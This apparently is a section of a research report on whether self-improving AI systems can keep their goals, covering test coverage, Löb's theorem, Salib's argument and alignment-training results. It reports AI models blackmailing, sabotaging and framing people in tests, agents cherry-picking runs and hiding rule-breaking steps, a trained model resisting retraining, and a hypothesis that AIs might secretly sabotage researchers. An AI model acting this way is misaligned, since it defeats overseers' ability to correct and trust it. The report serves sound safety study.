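The self-improving systems described so far mostly keep a change because it raised a score. This is often enough to make a system more capable, but it is much less reliable for keeping the system's goals the same as it improves, because a better mathematics score is little evidence of what a system will do when it has a chance to cheat. A system's goals here are the outcomes its actions consistently tend towards, including in new situations. The word does not imply that the system has feelings or desires.

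### Why tests reveal capability better than goals

Lost capability usually shows up in ordinary testing. If a change cuts a model's accuracy from 70% to 60%, a few hundred questions will reveal it. A change of goals may affect behaviour only in rare situations, such as when the system could act unobserved. If a fraction q of situations would expose the change, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is

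(1 − q)ⁿ.

If each test has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing a change in the system's goals, 1,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. A developer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of detecting it. If the tests never include a situation that would reveal the change, adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

Two different goals can also produce the same training score. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests, each of which needed a key. Training always provided more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped the AI open as many chests as possible. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Its training scores could not have shown whether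 it sought only to open chests or also to collect keys.

In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations. This can happen whenever a system trains a successor, even if both use the same reward.

### Knowing how goals are encoded

Lermen thinks self-understanding might help an AI keep its goals, because the AI would probably know how its network encodes them. AIs that automate research without this knowledge would face an alignment problem (how to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend) each time they built a successor. Each generation could drift further from the original goals.

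Even a small risk of altering the goals with each change adds up. If each change preserves the goals with probability p, independently of the others, k changes preserve them with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.99, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 changes. Understanding its own architecture and weights could help a system by raising p, or by allowing it to notice and correct drift before the next change.

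One participant in the forum debate about deep learning and self-improvement claimed that verifying that a change to a network preserves a non-trivial property, such as its values, would probably require an analysis about as complex as the weights themselves. A network with 8 billion weights has no line of code that specifies its goal, so there is no short passage to compare before and after a change.

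This is plausible for a guarantee covering every possible input, such as the proof a Gödel machine requires. It is less convincing for changes that only make the network faster, since an engineer can check these without knowing what the weights do. The same participant thought such changes were probably the safest kind of self-improvement. Retraining is much harder to check because its purpose is to change the answers.

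The claim also weakens the case for self-understanding as a practical solution. If a full analysis of the weights is infeasible, an AI with access to its own weights would also have to rely on partial evidence. Lermen's argument works only if the part of the network that encodes goals is much easier to understand than the whole.

Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted better behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. If a system wrote down its goals for a successor, its account could be too favourable in the same way, and the successor trained on that account would learn the behaviour it describes rather than the system's actual behaviour.

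### Stable self-improvement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, studied a formal version of the problem. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the aim in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* as building an agent that rationally pursues a goal, is willing to modify itself, and very probably pursues the same goal afterwards.

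The main difficulty comes from logic. Before handing control to a successor that acts on proofs, an agent would like to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor reasons by the same rules, the agent is in effect trying to certify its own reasoning. Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, prevents this. For a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, it states that

if the system proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S.

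A system that proved the quoted statement for every sentence S would therefore prove every sentence, including false ones. So an agent that reasons only by proof can't give blanket approval to a successor with the same rules, even if those rules are sound.

Christiano doubts that this is an especially important problem for AI safety. He imagines an agent A that shares our values, estimates quantities as well as people do, and is considering whether to build another agent, B. The value of a future containing B is one more quantity for A to estimate, and A won't predictably overestimate or underestimate it. A therefore needs only good judgement under uncertainty, not a special theory of successors. Christiano expects researchers to solve the problem of building such judgement on the way to human-level AI, or to be able to delegate it safely to such an AI.

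He also rejects the demand for formal self-trust. People trust their own judgement because it has been right before, and they revise it when new evidence arrives. An AI could treat its own conclusions the same way, as it would a well-informed colleague's opinion.

Christiano argues that the series of changes may be short, in which case each step would need less certainty than in a long series. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8, by which point the system can redo its earlier design work much better. If each change has a 99% chance of preserving the system's goals, ten changes preserve them about 90% of the time, compared with 37% for 100 changes. Developers can also test small changes in batches and have the previous version monitor its successor at work. Christiano thinks it is also fairly easy to avoid the most worrying errors, which leave a program working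 almost exactly as intended but subtly change its aim.

His thought experiment assumes that A already shares our values and has sound judgement, which is much of what is in doubt. When Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method, they repeated runs and kept the luckiest results, so they would be poor judges of whether a successor was safe.

Monitoring a successor may also become harder. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Christiano suggests that the calculation behind a decision to deceive could be monitored. If that calculation never appears as text, an observer would have to find it in the model's activations.

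### Salib's argument that AI will avoid self-improvement

If an AI can't be sure that an improved version will share its goals, it may have a reason not to make one. Salib, a law professor, bases this argument on three standard premises about AI's danger to people: alignment is hard, any level of capability can go with any goal, and almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gain resources. He argues that all three apply equally to an AI considering building a better AI.

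In his example, AI1 makes paper clips and considers building a more capable AI2. If AI1 copies its reward function into AI2, and the function counts only each system's own clips, the two will compete for metal. AI1 could avoid this by having both systems share a single reward. But training may have taught AI1 to value bending metal rather than making clips, while AI2 might discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. AI2 would then make more paper clips, but AI1 would regard AI2 as a failure.

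An AI can copy its reward function because the function is readable code, but it can't easily copy its learned goals, which training has spread across billions of weights. In Salib's account, then, not understanding its own weights gives an AI a reason not to improve itself, but doesn't make it unable to do so.

Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders.

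| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves, then pauses when it sees the risk | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
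| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He considers the third order by far the most likely, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, if the AIs have any influence over it. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts of AI risk assume, though not impossible.

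### Indifference, error, orders and solutions

The argument covers only systems that act as if they were pursuing lasting goals. An AI that completes each task as instructed, and has no further goal that a successor might abandon, has no reason to avoid improving itself. Salib accepts this and warns that people might use tool-like systems that are unaware of their situation to improve AI. The agents described earlier in this report rewrote their own programs, and in some cases their own weights, when researchers asked them to.

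An AI might also fail to see the danger. Salib thinks this is unlikely in a system able to improve itself, because deliberate improvement requires knowing that one has goals and that a better system might pursue them differently. But evolution strategies and the small Qwen model's edits to itself produced gains without that knowledge. Salib allows for improvement through outside selection and expects it to be less reliable than directed research, but these experiments show that it can work. An AI could understand the general risk and still misjudge a particular successor. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain the risk arguments, but explaining them is different from applying them correctly to its own decisions.

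People may order an AI to keep improving itself, or improve it themselves. Salib expects competition between companies and countries to push them to continue, and suggests that AIs might cooperate to resist. AIs could show one another their code, and the first few capable systems could coordinate more easily than dozens of laboratories. They might corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their programs. This would slow the growth of capability, but AIs secretly sabotaging the people they work for is itself a serious danger. Developers who noticed the sabotage would probably try to train it away.

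Finally, an AI might solve alignment before it can improve itself. Salib replies that alignment would then have to be easier than improving AI, which people can already do, so people should be able to solve it soon as well. This treats alignment as something one has either solved or not. An AI could instead accept some risk. Suppose an improved successor would achieve three times as much for the AI's goal if it kept that goal, and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance that it does, building the successor is worthwhile on average when

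3p > 1,

so a chance of just over one in three is enough. If people are likely to build a more capable rival anyway, waiting is worth less and the AI could accept an even lower chance. A successor that might destroy its maker would raise the threshold. Salib's reasoning shows why a goal-directed AI might be cautious, but not that it would always refuse.

### How well alignment training carries over

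The developers of current models have the weights, the training data, the code and a great deal of general skill. Their record is the best available evidence of how well someone with these resources can control a system's goals.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to remove a fault that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In tests using fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when this served a goal they had been given. The researchers first had to find the cause. They considered flaws in the training for good behaviour, side effects of other training, and gaps in the safety training, and their experiments mainly supported the last explanation. Most of the safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, and it did not carry over well when the models acted as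 agents.

The team then retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour across the three tests.

| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Harmful behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22 |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15 |
| The same, with explicit ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3 |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1 |
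| An AI advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 |

Thousands of examples of the right action achieved little, while examples that also gave good reasons worked much better. The advice examples looked least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. They worked as well as the largest set while using one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader audit. The most important step in preparing them was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

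Training directly on cases like the test was less trustworthy because it reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on the separate audit, which made the fault harder to detect without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A self-improving system that kept whichever successor passed its goal tests could likewise keep one with faults the tests no longer detected.

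Other training carried over well to behaviour it did not target. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither targeted blackmail. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to discourage harmful behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why the methods work, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

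Earlier training can also change the effect of later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents. If a system repeated only the last stage of its own training on a successor, the successor could therefore end up with different goals.

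In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account is broader and more recent than the successes that Kutasov and colleagues report, but compatible with them, since some methods can carry over well even if many don't. Even the people with the best access to Claude's weights can't yet read its goals from them. Lindsey's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but over the past year it has moved towards work that could help safety sooner, such as tracing the causes of particular incidents.

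### An AI in the developers' position

AI agents have begun to do this work themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small models to correct ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each test, they measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

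closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, so a method couldn't score well by fixing only the easy tests. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, give (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4. For all ten faults, the best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over.

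In the experiment closest to an AI aligning its own successor, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, it tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet did not need to know how its own weights encoded its goals. This is good evidence that an AI can use general skill and measurement to correct known faults, even in a stronger model.

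The experiment is weaker evidence about preserving goals. People had chosen the ten faults and built tests for them, whereas a system guarding against goal drift would need to detect changes that nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a successor would probably go through. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including cases in which an agent hid a step that broke the rules.

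An AI that trains a successor might also pass on something nobody asked for. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause allowing a model to refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same technique worked for other beliefs. This is one user's anecdote. Claude found no record of why it had added the clause, which could have been an ordinary mistake.

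A self-modifying AI would in some ways have an easier task than Anthropic's developers, because they were trying to give a model better goals and it would only need to keep the ones it had. It could start from an exact copy of its weights, make small changes, and compare the copy's answers with its own on millions of inputs. Its existing behaviour would be the standard for comparison, so it wouldn't have to define its goals in words. If it could also recognise how its activations represented those goals, it could look for changes that its tests had missed. Current models show only limited ability of this kind.

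Comparing its successor's behaviour with its own would still tell the system only about the inputs it tried, and the comparison would become less useful as the successor grew more capable. A better system should often act differently from its predecessor, which would have to judge whether each difference came from greater skill or from a different goal.

Keeping goals unchanged would also preserve any faults in them. If Claude Sonnet 4 had been able to protect its goals from change, Anthropic's retraining might have failed to remove the tendencies that led it to blackmail, sabotage or frame people in 22% of the tests.
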